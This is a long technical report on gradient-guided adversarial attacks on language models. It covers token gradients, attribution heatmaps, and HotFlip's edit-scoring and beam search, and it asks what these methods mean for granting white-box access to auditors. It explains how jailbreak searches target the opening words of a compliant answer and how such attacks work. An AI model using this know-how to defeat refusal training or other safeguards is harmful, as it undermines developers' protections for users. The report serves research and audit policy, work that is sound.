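# Gradient-guided attacks on language models and what they mean for white-box access

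## What are token gradients, and who can compute them?

A token gradient is a list of numbers showing how a language model's output would respond to small changes in one piece of its input text. Researchers use token gradients to explain what a model did, for instance by scoring how much each word of a question contributed to the answer. They can also guide a search for words that make the model fail. Such attacks began in 2017 with small programs that sorted news stories and film reviews, and since 2023 the targets have included chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. The developers of the most capable systems mostly keep that access to themselves, though safety researchers and outside auditors have been asking for it.

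### From words to numbers

A language model processes text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a character that is processed as one unit. The model's vocabulary is its full set of tokens, each with an index number. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example in which the phrase "Thanks for all the" becomes the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The indices are only labels and their sizes don't measure anything, so arithmetic on them would be meaningless.

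The model therefore represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. The embeddings form a table called the embedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 16,384 numbers in each embedding, so its matrix has about 2.1 billion entries.

In practice, the software fetches the token's row from the embedding matrix. This lookup has no slope to measure, because nothing lies between row 5 and row 6. Jurafsky and Martin describe an equivalent operation that avoids this problem. The token is written as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and holds a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, and this vector is multiplied by the embedding matrix. The multiplication scales each row by its entry in the vector and adds the results, so the rows with a 0 contribute nothing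 and the chosen row comes out unchanged.

The result is the same as before, but multiplication also works for entries such as 0.99 and 0.01. No real text corresponds to a vector like that, but the model can still compute an output from it. One can therefore ask how fast the output would change if the entry for any token in the vocabulary rose slightly, including the 127,999 or so tokens whose entries are 0 because they do not appear at that place in the text.

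### Loss, forward pass, backward pass

The change in a model's output is tracked with a single number called the loss, which measures how far the output is from a stated target. A language model's last step is to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the target is the token that actually came next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

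An attacker can choose any text as the target, true or false, and look for inputs that lower the loss. If the target has several tokens, the attacker adds up their losses, computing each one as if the model had already produced the target tokens before it. This lets the attacker compute the loss for the whole target in one run of the model.

That run from input to output is called the forward pass, and using it to get the exact loss for one input is called a loss query. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers, computing how fast the loss changes with each layer's inputs. When it reaches the embeddings, a final multiplication by the embedding matrix turns the result into one number per vocabulary token.

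To illustrate the last step, take a film-review classifier with a vocabulary of four tokens, each with a two-number embedding: "good" is (2, 1), "fine" is (1, 1), "dull" is (0, −1) and "bad" is (−1, 0). The review contains "good", the correct label is "positive", and the loss measures distance from that label. Suppose the backward pass returns (−0.5, 0.2) at the position of "good". Multiplying each embedding by these two rates and adding the results gives −0.8 for "good", −0.3 for "fine", −0.2 for "dull" and 0.5 for "bad". These four numbers are the token gradient at that position. Subtracting the value for "good" from the value for "bad" gives 1.3, so replacing "good" with "bad" should raise the loss by about that much. This is a first-order estimate, which assumes the loss changes along a straight line from one token to the other. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), the first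 attack covered in this report, is based on that subtraction.

Computing a token gradient takes little computation. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight coding model, estimates that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and that the backward pass in training takes about twice as much. (The weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves.) *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that for each matrix multiplication, the backward pass computes one gradient for the inputs and another for the weights, each requiring as much arithmetic as the original multiplication. Someone who wants only a token gradient can skip the weight gradients. The backward pass then takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, or slightly more, because the attention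 layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input.

Token gradients estimate how every possible single-token swap at every position would change the loss, using roughly the compute of two forward passes. Measuring the exact effects would take one forward pass per swap, or about 2.6 million for a 20-token passage and a vocabulary of 128,000. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, dismiss this exhaustive approach as infeasible. The saving is useful only to the extent that the estimates are accurate, which is far from guaranteed for text.

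### Why text is harder to attack than images

The idea of searching for inputs that break a model came from work on images. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed machine-learning model misclassify or misbehave. A standard example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are adversarial examples found by a search algorithm, but people write many others by hand, as role-play or long persuasive conversations, without using gradients. Success is also harder to judge than with a misread stop sign. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition, so attackers who want a loss to minimise must use a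 proxy. They usually target the opening words of a compliant answer, on the theory that a model that starts to comply will continue.

An attacker can follow the gradient almost directly when the input is an image, because pixel brightness varies on a nearly continuous scale. The attacker computes the gradient, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. Each intermediate result is still an image, and each step is small enough for the gradient's straight-line estimate to hold.

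In the film review, a small step that raises the loss moves "good" from (2, 1) to perhaps (1.95, 1.02), but no token has that embedding. An attacker typing text can enter only whole tokens, so they have to jump to another one, such as "fine" or "bad". The loss may curve over that distance, so an estimate that was accurate close to "good" can be badly wrong, even about whether the loss goes up or down. Swaps also interact, since changing one token changes the gradient at every other position. The search space is also enormous, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 different strings of 20 tokens.

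An experiment by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, shows how much this mattered in mid-2023. They tried to make open models produce chosen toxic words. With models that accept pictures, following the gradient on the pixels worked every time on all four systems tested. With text, they used two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, which could use up to 30 tokens. The higher success rate was 8% against Vicuna, a chatbot trained against toxic output, and 84% against GPT-2, an older model with no such training.

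Carlini and colleagues suspected that the 8% reflected weak search methods rather than Vicuna's resistance to attack. To check, they used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2 produce very unlikely tokens, which gave them a set of problems known to have solutions. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. The test covered only GPT-2, so it could not prove that Vicuna was breakable, but it showed that a failed attack was very weak evidence of a model's safety. They conjectured that a better search over text would succeed where these had failed, and later that year Zou and colleagues produced one.

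Rando and colleagues are skeptical of gradient-guided attacks in general. They write that discrete search over text is extremely inefficient and "close to random search", and that human experts often produce the best attacks. Whether they are right matters for white-box access, because if the gradient adds little to an attack, withholding it from outsiders gives little protection.

### Who can compute one

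Access to a model comes in degrees. Authors label these degrees differently, so it is safer to define them by what the user receives.

| Access | What the user receives | What the user can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's replies | Whether a given input worked; no loss and no gradient |
| Text with probabilities | Replies, plus the probabilities of output tokens | The exact loss for one input at a time, if the probabilities cover the target |
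| Gradients and activations through an interface | The results of forward and backward passes on a model that someone else hosts | Token gradients for any input, and most other analyses of the model's internals |
| Full weights | The model itself | All of the above, plus unlimited copying and modification |

A user who can see only the model's text output can still attack it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists manual attacks, gradient-free searches, and attacks developed on a different model and then tried on this one. But when the model refuses, the user can't tell how close the attack came to working.

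Probabilities provide that measure, but not the gradient. If an image classifier returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the score changes, a technique NIST calls zeroth-order optimisation. A text interface accepts only whole tokens, so the user cannot make such small changes. They can measure the exact effect of one swap per query, but cannot get estimates for the entire vocabulary at once.

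An interface to a model's internals closes the gap without giving users the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes one that already exists for research. A user writes an experiment as ordinary code, and the software turns it into a graph of operations and sends it to a server where the model is already running. The server carries out those operations during the model's own computation and returns only the values the user asked to save, which can include gradients and activations (the intermediate numbers that the layers pass to one another). Casper and colleagues call this arrangement "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison, it permits every attack and analysis that having the weights does, except copying the weights.

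White-box access here means the ability to use a model's weights, activations and gradients, directly or through an interface. Black-box access means the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Sources differ on where to draw these lines. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes activations, along with output probabilities, as intermediate "grey-box" access and reserves "white-box" for access that includes gradients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts full activations as white-box. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker also includes knowledge of the training data, which a backward pass does not require.

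A developer can compute token gradients on its own models, and anyone with the hardware can do the same on open-weight models. Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, though. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion weights takes up a terabyte of graphics-card memory when it runs. They also looked at 184 papers that study the insides of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% worked on models that scored under 40% on a standard multiple-choice exam, even though much stronger open models were available. They attribute this partly to engineering obstacles, which their service is meant to remove.

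The developers of the most powerful models, however, run them on their own machines and, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes, let outsiders send queries and sometimes see probabilities. Outside evaluators often get no more than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that grey-box and white-box access for third parties is "currently highly limited" and depends on the developer's discretion. It names some cases of deeper access: pre-release tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by the American and British government institutes, and pilots with the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research.

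An auditor trying to find which words led a model to refuse would run the same backward pass as an attacker looking for words that would stop it from refusing. This raises the question of who should be able to obtain the resulting gradients.

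## How did word-importance scores come to be used for attacks?

An attribution is a score for how much an input token contributed to a model's output. Researchers often display attributions as a heatmap, with the highest-scoring words in the strongest colours. Auditors can use a heatmap to check whether a model reaches its answers for sensible reasons, but attackers can also use it to find words that sway the output more than they should and write inputs that exploit them. Attackers can also have a program choose edits directly from the gradient. Researchers were using both kinds of attack by 2018. Withholding gradients hinders automated attacks much more than handwritten ones.

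### Three ways to score a word

Suppose a toy model takes two words as input. Each word's embedding is a single number, x1 for the first word and x2 for the second, and the loss is J = x1² − 3x1 + 3 + 0.2·x2. If both embeddings are 1, the loss is 1.2. Its derivative with respect to x1 is 2x1 − 3, which is −1 here, and its derivative with respect to x2 is always 0.2. The gradient is therefore (−1, 0.2), and the first word matters more because its derivative is larger in absolute value.

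Plain gradient saliency scores each word by the size of its gradient, here 1 and 0.2. In a real model, each word's embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and so does its gradient, so the software has to reduce the gradient to a single score. It often does this by taking the square root of the sum of the squares. This discards the sign, so the score no longer shows whether the word pushed the model towards its output or away from it.

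Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each number in a word's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by comparison with linear models. Engineers debug a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the value it applies to, and a gradient is the closest thing a neural network has to a coefficient. The toy words' embeddings are both 1, so their scores equal their gradients, −1 and 0.2. In the film-review example, the −0.8 for "good" was a gradient-times-input score. The other three numbers in that token gradient are the equivalent scores for words that were not in the review.

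Gradient times input also gives a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if a word were removed by setting its embedding to zero. For the first toy word, it predicts a rise of 1, but the loss would actually rise by 2, from 1.2 to 3.2, because the curve gets steeper toward zero. The error can be much larger. If the first word's embedding were 1.5, its gradient would be 0 and so would both scores, even though removing the word would raise the loss by 2.25.

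Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to fix this problem. The method starts from a baseline input that carries no information, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero, and follows a straight line from there to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, F is the output or loss to explain, and i indexes one number in the embeddings. The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the term in front of it is the distance from the baseline to the input. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding.

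In the toy model, the first word's gradient is −3 at the baseline and −1 at the input. It averages −2 over the path, so the word scores −2. The second word scores 0.2. The scores add up to −1.8, exactly the change in loss from 3 at the baseline to 1.2 at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds for standard neural networks. Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. The researchers found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the exact value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

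Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. For example, the smaller of two numbers rises from 0 to 1 as the pair goes from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to the first number, while a method from the economics of cost-sharing credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is "somewhat subjective".

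### Attacks written by people who read the scores

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, used gradients to find influential phrases and then wrote the edits themselves. One target model sorted short factual descriptions into 14 classes such as Company, Building and Film. They first tried a standard image attack, which shifts the whole input along the gradient, but it turned the text into gibberish. They then ran the backward pass on every training example, marked the 50 characters with the largest gradients in each, and collected the phrases where those characters clustered.

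The most common such phrase for the Building class was "historic". Inserting that word into a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the model's label from Company (99.7% confidence) to Building (88.6%). When a phrase would have looked odd on its own, Liang and colleagues worked several into a plausible sentence. For example, adding an invented remark that a light aircraft had appeared in an American romantic movie changed the label for the aircraft's description from Means of Transportation to Film.

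Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) took this approach further in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, using integrated gradients to study three question-answering models. One answered questions about photographs and got 61.1% right. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", it correctly answered "very", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high importance scores. It gave the same answer when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical".

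Across the dataset, the top-scoring words were mostly generic, such as "what", "how", "there" and "doing", while informative nouns often scored very low. Further tests confirmed that the model was ignoring much of the question. The researchers replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that consistently scored low, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The model still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its accuracy, but it kept 44.3% of it with the image alone and no question at all.

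The researchers then wrote three prefixes that added no meaning but used the generic words with high scores: "in not a lot of words", "in not many words" and "what is the answer to". Each one cut accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%. When a question counted as failed if any of the three prefixes broke it, accuracy fell to 19%. Since any unfamiliar opening might confuse a model, the researchers also tried three prefixes made of low-scoring words: "tell me", "answer this" and "answer this for me". Counted the same way, these left accuracy at 46.9%. They were shorter on average, which could explain part of the gap, but there was also a gap between prefixes of the same length. Accuracy was 32.5% with "in not many words" and 49.8% with "answer this for me", which are both four words long.

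The second model answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as taking the first row or moving to the next one. Integrated gradients showed that small function words often triggered these choices. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and without "at" the model got the answer wrong. Mudrakarta and colleagues built four phrases from such trigger words and added them before or after the questions. Together the four phrases cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Two of them cut it to 5.6%, while two phrases made of low-scoring words cut it only to 27.1%.

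For the third model, which answered questions about a passage of text, the researchers used attributions to predict which attacks would work. They took 1,000 cases of an existing attack that adds a misleading sentence to the passage. The attack succeeded in 37% of cases where the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and in 60% of the other cases. An attacker could therefore succeed more often by keeping those words in the added sentence.

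Mudrakarta and colleagues regard the attacks as evidence that the attributions were sound. The attacks are good evidence for the scores in aggregate, but weaker evidence for the attribution of any single answer. The researchers chose words by how often they scored highly over many questions, so errors on individual questions could cancel out.

### Attacks that use the gradient directly

A program can act on importance scores without anyone interpreting them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) did this with images in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They adapted saliency maps, until then a tool for visualising what a network responds to, so that a program could select which pixels to change. The program made a handwritten-digit classifier give a chosen wrong answer 97% of the time, changing about 4% of the input on average.

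In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) automated the use of gradients on text to test explanations. Their method, input reduction, scores every word by gradient times input, deletes the least important one, and repeats both steps as long as the model's prediction stays the same. If the scores measure importance well, the remaining words should be the ones that justify the prediction.

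Input reduction usually left too few words for people to answer correctly, even though the model still could. In one example, a model read a passage about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When input reduction shortened the question to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the method cut questions about passages and images to 2.3 words, and the sentences in a test of logical inference to 1.5. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples from each task. With the shortened versions, people's accuracy fell from 81% to 32% on the passage questions and from 76% to 41% on the image questions. When asked to compare the shortened questions with ones that had lost words at random, people showed little preference.

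Feng and colleagues attribute much of this to the models. In a question about where the Broncos football team practised, "Broncos" had the lowest score and was removed first. The score was accurate, since the model's confidence barely changed without the word. A better model would have become less confident at that point, but these models had never learned to lower their confidence on meaningless inputs. After further training that rewarded uncertainty on shortened examples, reduced questions about passages averaged 5 words, up from 2.3.

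They also found that removing one supposedly unimportant word could sharply change the importance scores. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single removal. The words interact, so each score holds only for one exact sentence, even though a heatmap makes the scores look like independent contributions.

Researchers soon began to treat input reduction as an attack too. TextAttack, a software toolkit for attacking language models, includes it as an "attack recipe". *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) also classes it as an adversarial attack, because it creates nonsense inputs that still produce high-confidence predictions. The paper presents a toolkit for explaining language models that includes both explanations and attacks. The explanation methods are plain gradient saliency, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad,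 which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. The attacks are input reduction and HotFlip. In a demonstration on a film review, HotFlip replaced "anyone" with "inadequate" in "I would recommend it to anyone", which changed the predicted sentiment from positive to negative.

All five methods call the same function, which returns the gradient for each token embedding. Wallace and colleagues describe attacks as "a different lens into a model". A heatmap shows which words a prediction is sensitive to, and HotFlip finds a specific replacement that changes that prediction.

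### How faithful are the scores?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model actually did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tests this by requiring the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone edits the input. Gradient scores fail this test because people delete or replace whole words, and a gradient describes only tiny changes, as the toy model showed. The effect of deletions can be measured directly, but a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, found little agreement on which scores are faithful or how to measure faithfulness.

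According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), many researchers consider gradient scores more faithful than attention weights, the numbers that control how much each token draws on the others. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) got results that point the other way. They kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived, then did the same for 50 random selections of equal size. Across seven language models and four English datasets, gradient scores did worse than the typical random selection in 14 of 28 tests, while attention did worse in 4.

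In the worst cases, the gradient put the most weight on function words at the start of the sentence. For a review that called a film "gorgeous" and "seductive", it picked out "a" and "movie". Yet gradient scores also produced the best result in the comparison, beating 97.2% of random selections for one Llama model on a logical inference task. The figure was still 90.1% when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unselected words with words from other texts instead of deleting them. Other results depended heavily on the choice of test. For another Llama model on the same task, attention scores beat 86.4% of random selections when the unselected words were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced. The scores' faithfulness was essentially uncorrelated with their agreement with the words that human annotators had marked as important.

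Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested all three gradient scores on a Llama and a Mistral chat model, with random scores as the control. They corrected for a bias in earlier tests towards methods that happened to keep more words. When they kept the high-scoring words, all three methods beat random scores on average for both models. When they removed those words instead, the methods beat random scores for only one model. The advantage mostly appeared when at least half of the words remained, so the scores are a poor guide to the few words that matter most.

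Most of the models in these two studies were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer, and most of the tasks were similar to classifying reviews. The results give no evidence that an auditor could safely rely on a gradient heatmap for a single answer without checking it. An easy check is to edit the highlighted words and see whether the output changes.

### Why a poor explanation can still guide an attack

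An attacker runs that check anyway. Madsen and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that an importance score is faithful but easy to show that an attack works, because this only requires showing that the prediction changed and the correct answer did not. A bad gradient-based guess wastes one of the attacker's loss queries, while a bad heatmap may leave an auditor with a false belief about the model.

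The attacker also needs only one good suggestion out of many. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten of the swaps with the best gradient scores lowers the attacker's loss, compared with one in a hundred random swaps. An explanation that was wrong nine times out of ten would be useless. But an attacker who tests 20 of the top-scoring swaps has about an 88% chance of finding at least one that helps, compared with 18% for 20 random swaps, if the swaps succeed or fail independently. How accurate the gradient is in real searches is a question for later measurements.

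Some faults in an explanation do not matter to an attacker. A heatmap that highlights "a" and "movie" does little to explain why a review is positive, but if changing "a" flips the prediction, the attack succeeds. Scores that shift after every edit are not a problem either, because a search program can recompute the gradient each time.

Attackers can also obtain importance scores without gradients. Feng and colleagues define a word's importance as the drop in the model's confidence when the word is missing, and they use the gradient only as a shortcut. Without the gradient, scoring a 20-word question takes about 20 extra loss queries, which anyone who can see output probabilities can run. One version of Liang and colleagues' attack found important phrases by blanking out parts of the text. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), Gao,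 Lanchantin and colleagues ranked words without gradients and then misspelled the top ones, which reduced the accuracy of one type of model by 68% on average.

Withholding gradients therefore does little to stop someone from finding which words matter and writing an attack around them, but it is a much bigger obstacle to a program that has to choose replacements from the whole vocabulary.

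## How does HotFlip use a gradient to choose an edit?

HotFlip is a search program that uses the token gradient to choose small edits to a text, making them until a classifier labels the text wrongly. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it for classifiers that read text character by character, so each token was a character and the vocabulary was an alphabet. They presented it as a way to find a classifier's weaknesses and to reduce them by training on the edited texts.

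### Scoring a swap

Suppose an attacker wants to replace token a with token b at position i. In the one-hot vector for that position, the entry for a falls from 1 to 0 and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. The swap is therefore a vector with −1 at a, +1 at b and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the token gradient, entry by entry, and adding the products gives the first-order estimate of the change in the loss J:

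estimated change in J = ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

Here xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ is the entry for token b at position i. HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every token, then picks the largest, because the aim is to raise the loss on the correct label. An attacker who wants a particular output measures the loss on that output instead and picks the most negative difference.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, write the same score in terms of embeddings:

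estimated change in J = (e_b − e_a) · ∇J

Here e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings, and ∇J is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i. In the film-review example, replacing "good" (2, 1) with "bad" (−1, 0) changes the embedding by (−3, −1). Multiplying each component by the matching component of the gradient (−0.5, 0.2) and adding the results gives 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, the same answer as before.

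Michel and colleagues note that scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes no more computation than the last step of a forward pass. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) reused the formula to search for phrases that fool a model on many inputs. They found that the scoring took less computation than a forward pass on every model they attacked.

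### Where the straight line goes wrong

The toy model from the earlier attribution example shows how the estimate can fail. Its loss is x1² − 3x1 + 3 + 0.2·x2, both words have the embedding 1, and the gradient for the first word is −1. Suppose the vocabulary contains three replacements for the first word, with embeddings 0, −1 and 5.

| Embedding of replacement | Distance moved | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
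|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| −1 | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| 5 | +4 | −4 | +12 |

An attacker using these estimates to raise the loss would choose the second replacement, which raises it by 6. The third would raise it by 12, but the estimate ranks it last because it predicts a decrease. The loss curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at 1.5. At 1 the curve slopes downward, so the straight-line estimate keeps falling past 1.5, where the real curve turns up. In this model the error is exactly the square of the distance moved, so it is 1 for the first replacement and 16 for the third.

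One remedy is to limit swaps to words with nearby embeddings. Michel and colleagues allowed only the ten nearest words, partly to preserve meaning and partly to make the straight-line assumption more likely to hold. The limit also weakened the attack. On one French-to-English translation model, the restricted attack lowered a standard quality score by 15%, compared with 26% without the limit. In the toy model, a similar limit would rule out the best swap.

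### Insertions, deletions and longer sequences

HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of swaps. Turning "cat" into "chat" puts "h" where "a" was, "a" where "t" was, and "t" in the empty slot after the word. A deletion shifts the characters the other way. HotFlip adds up the estimates for all N swaps and divides the total by √(2N), the length of a vector with N entries of −1 and N of +1. Without this division, an edit could get a high score simply by moving many characters.

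One edit is often not enough, and the best second edit depends on the first. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at once. At each step it computes a fresh gradient for each text, adds the estimated gain from every possible next edit to that text's running total, and keeps the b texts with the highest totals. Making r edits this way takes O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring every swap exactly would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With 10 texts of 200 characters, 8 edits and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 80 passes of each kind, while exact testing needs about 1.1 million forward passes.

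The running total consists entirely of estimates, so their errors add up. In a follow-up study, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) used the true loss for the edits already made, which the forward pass provides anyway, and the estimate only for the next edit. This version of the search worked better.

### Fooling a news classifier

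Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of news stories in four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. Their classifier mislabelled 8.27% of unedited stories. HotFlip could change up to 10% of a story's characters, but it could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. In a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%).

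The researchers counted an attack as a success only if the classifier's confidence in a wrong label reached a set threshold. Even at a threshold of 0.9, HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the stories. At a threshold of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. About 80% of its edits were swaps, and it deleted characters twice as often as it inserted them.

People could still read the edited stories. The researchers took 600 stories that the classifier had labelled correctly, edited half of them so that the classifier mislabelled them, and gave all 600 to crowd workers to label. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unedited stories and 85.71% on the edited ones.

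HotFlip also did much better than an attack that tried random character changes without gradients. But random changes are a weak baseline, because an attacker who can query the loss can search more carefully. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack. It replaces each character with a space to find the positions where the loss is most sensitive, tries every character there, and keeps the edit with the highest loss. On AG's News it fooled the language model BERT 98.51% of the time, with fewer than four character edits on average. The two studies attacked different classifiers, so their rates are not directly comparable, but gradients were not essential for this task, because an alphabet is small enough to test exhaustively at a few positions.

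The translation study suggests that gradients help more when the attacker has a specific goal. When the aim was to ruin a translation by editing every word, random edits often did nearly as much damage as gradient-guided ones, and random swaps of neighbouring letters did slightly more on German and Czech. But when the aim was to remove one chosen word from the translation of a French sentence, the gradient-guided attack needed an average of 1.9 character changes, compared with 7.7 for random edits, and about a quarter as many queries. It was not much faster, however, because the backward passes and the sorting of scores took up much of the time saved by making fewer queries. An attacker who wants a chatbot to give a particular answer also has a specific goal.

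### How good are the gradient's choices?

To check the gradient's estimates, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou flipped the highest-scoring character in every word of each German test sentence, then compared the sum of the estimates with the actual rise in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates ranked the sentences perfectly. They concluded that the gradient was good enough for ranking edits. But the test compared whole sentences, and longer sentences probably have larger estimated and actual rises, so it is weaker evidence that the gradient can rank competing edits within one sentence.

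Attackers can compensate for bad estimates by using the gradient only to shortlist edits, then running the model on each candidate to measure its exact loss. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) does this in a variant called HotFlip+, because the gradient's estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". Against a classifier that detects abusive comments, HotFlip+ needed an average of 3.2 character flips to change the output, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten and 56 for random flips. The extra forward passes made each attack take almost three times as long as with HotFlip.

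Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much the length of the shortlist matters. They replaced up to 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages and kept a replacement only if it raised GPT-2's loss on the passage. The average loss per token rose from 3.92 on clean text to 8.91 when they tested only the gradient's top choice at each position, and to 11.65 when they tested the top 100. In their main experiment, the loss reached 11.03 with a shortlist of 50, compared with 8.52 for random tokens at the same positions.

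The token ranked first by the gradient was thus only slightly better than a random one, and much of the attack's strength came from testing more candidates. The comparison slightly understates how good the top-ranked token was, because the attack kept the original token whenever the replacement failed to raise the loss. Chan and colleagues did not test shortlists of random tokens, so we can't tell from their results how much the gradient helped and how much the testing did.

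### Training on the edited texts

HotFlip was fast enough to generate new edited texts throughout a classifier's training, a practice called adversarial training. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues skipped the beam search and made all the top-scoring flips at once after a single backward pass. They compared this training with ordinary training and with two other ways of altering the training texts, then attacked every classifier with the full beam search.

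| Training method | Error on clean stories | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits gave the lowest attack success rate and made the classifier slightly more accurate on clean stories, but more than two-thirds of attacks still succeeded. The researchers called this unacceptable and attributed it mainly to training with a quick attack but testing with a stronger one.

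In the translation study, adversarial training took three times as long as ordinary training. It raised the French model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to a human translation, from 5.36 to 31.94 on attacked text. The score on clean text fell slightly, from 37.54 to 37.15. The attacked text came from the same quick type of attack used in training, which probably makes the defence look better than it would against a full search.

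In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested such a defence against exhaustive search, the strongest attack possible. They trained a film-review classifier on HotFlip edits, limited to three typos per review, each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. They then tried every permitted combination of typos, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence, and counted a review as correct only if no combination changed the label.

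Training on HotFlip edits raised the classifier's accuracy from 36.5% to 74.9% under HotFlip attack, but only from 10.3% to 25.8% under the exhaustive search. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore protection against the typos that HotFlip finds. For instance, HotFlip did not find that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" would flip the label. The gap was much smaller on AG's News with up to two typos, where the HotFlip-trained classifier scored 85.5% under HotFlip and 81.6% under exhaustive search. A developer who tests a model only with HotFlip can still badly overestimate its robustness.

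### From characters to words and tokens

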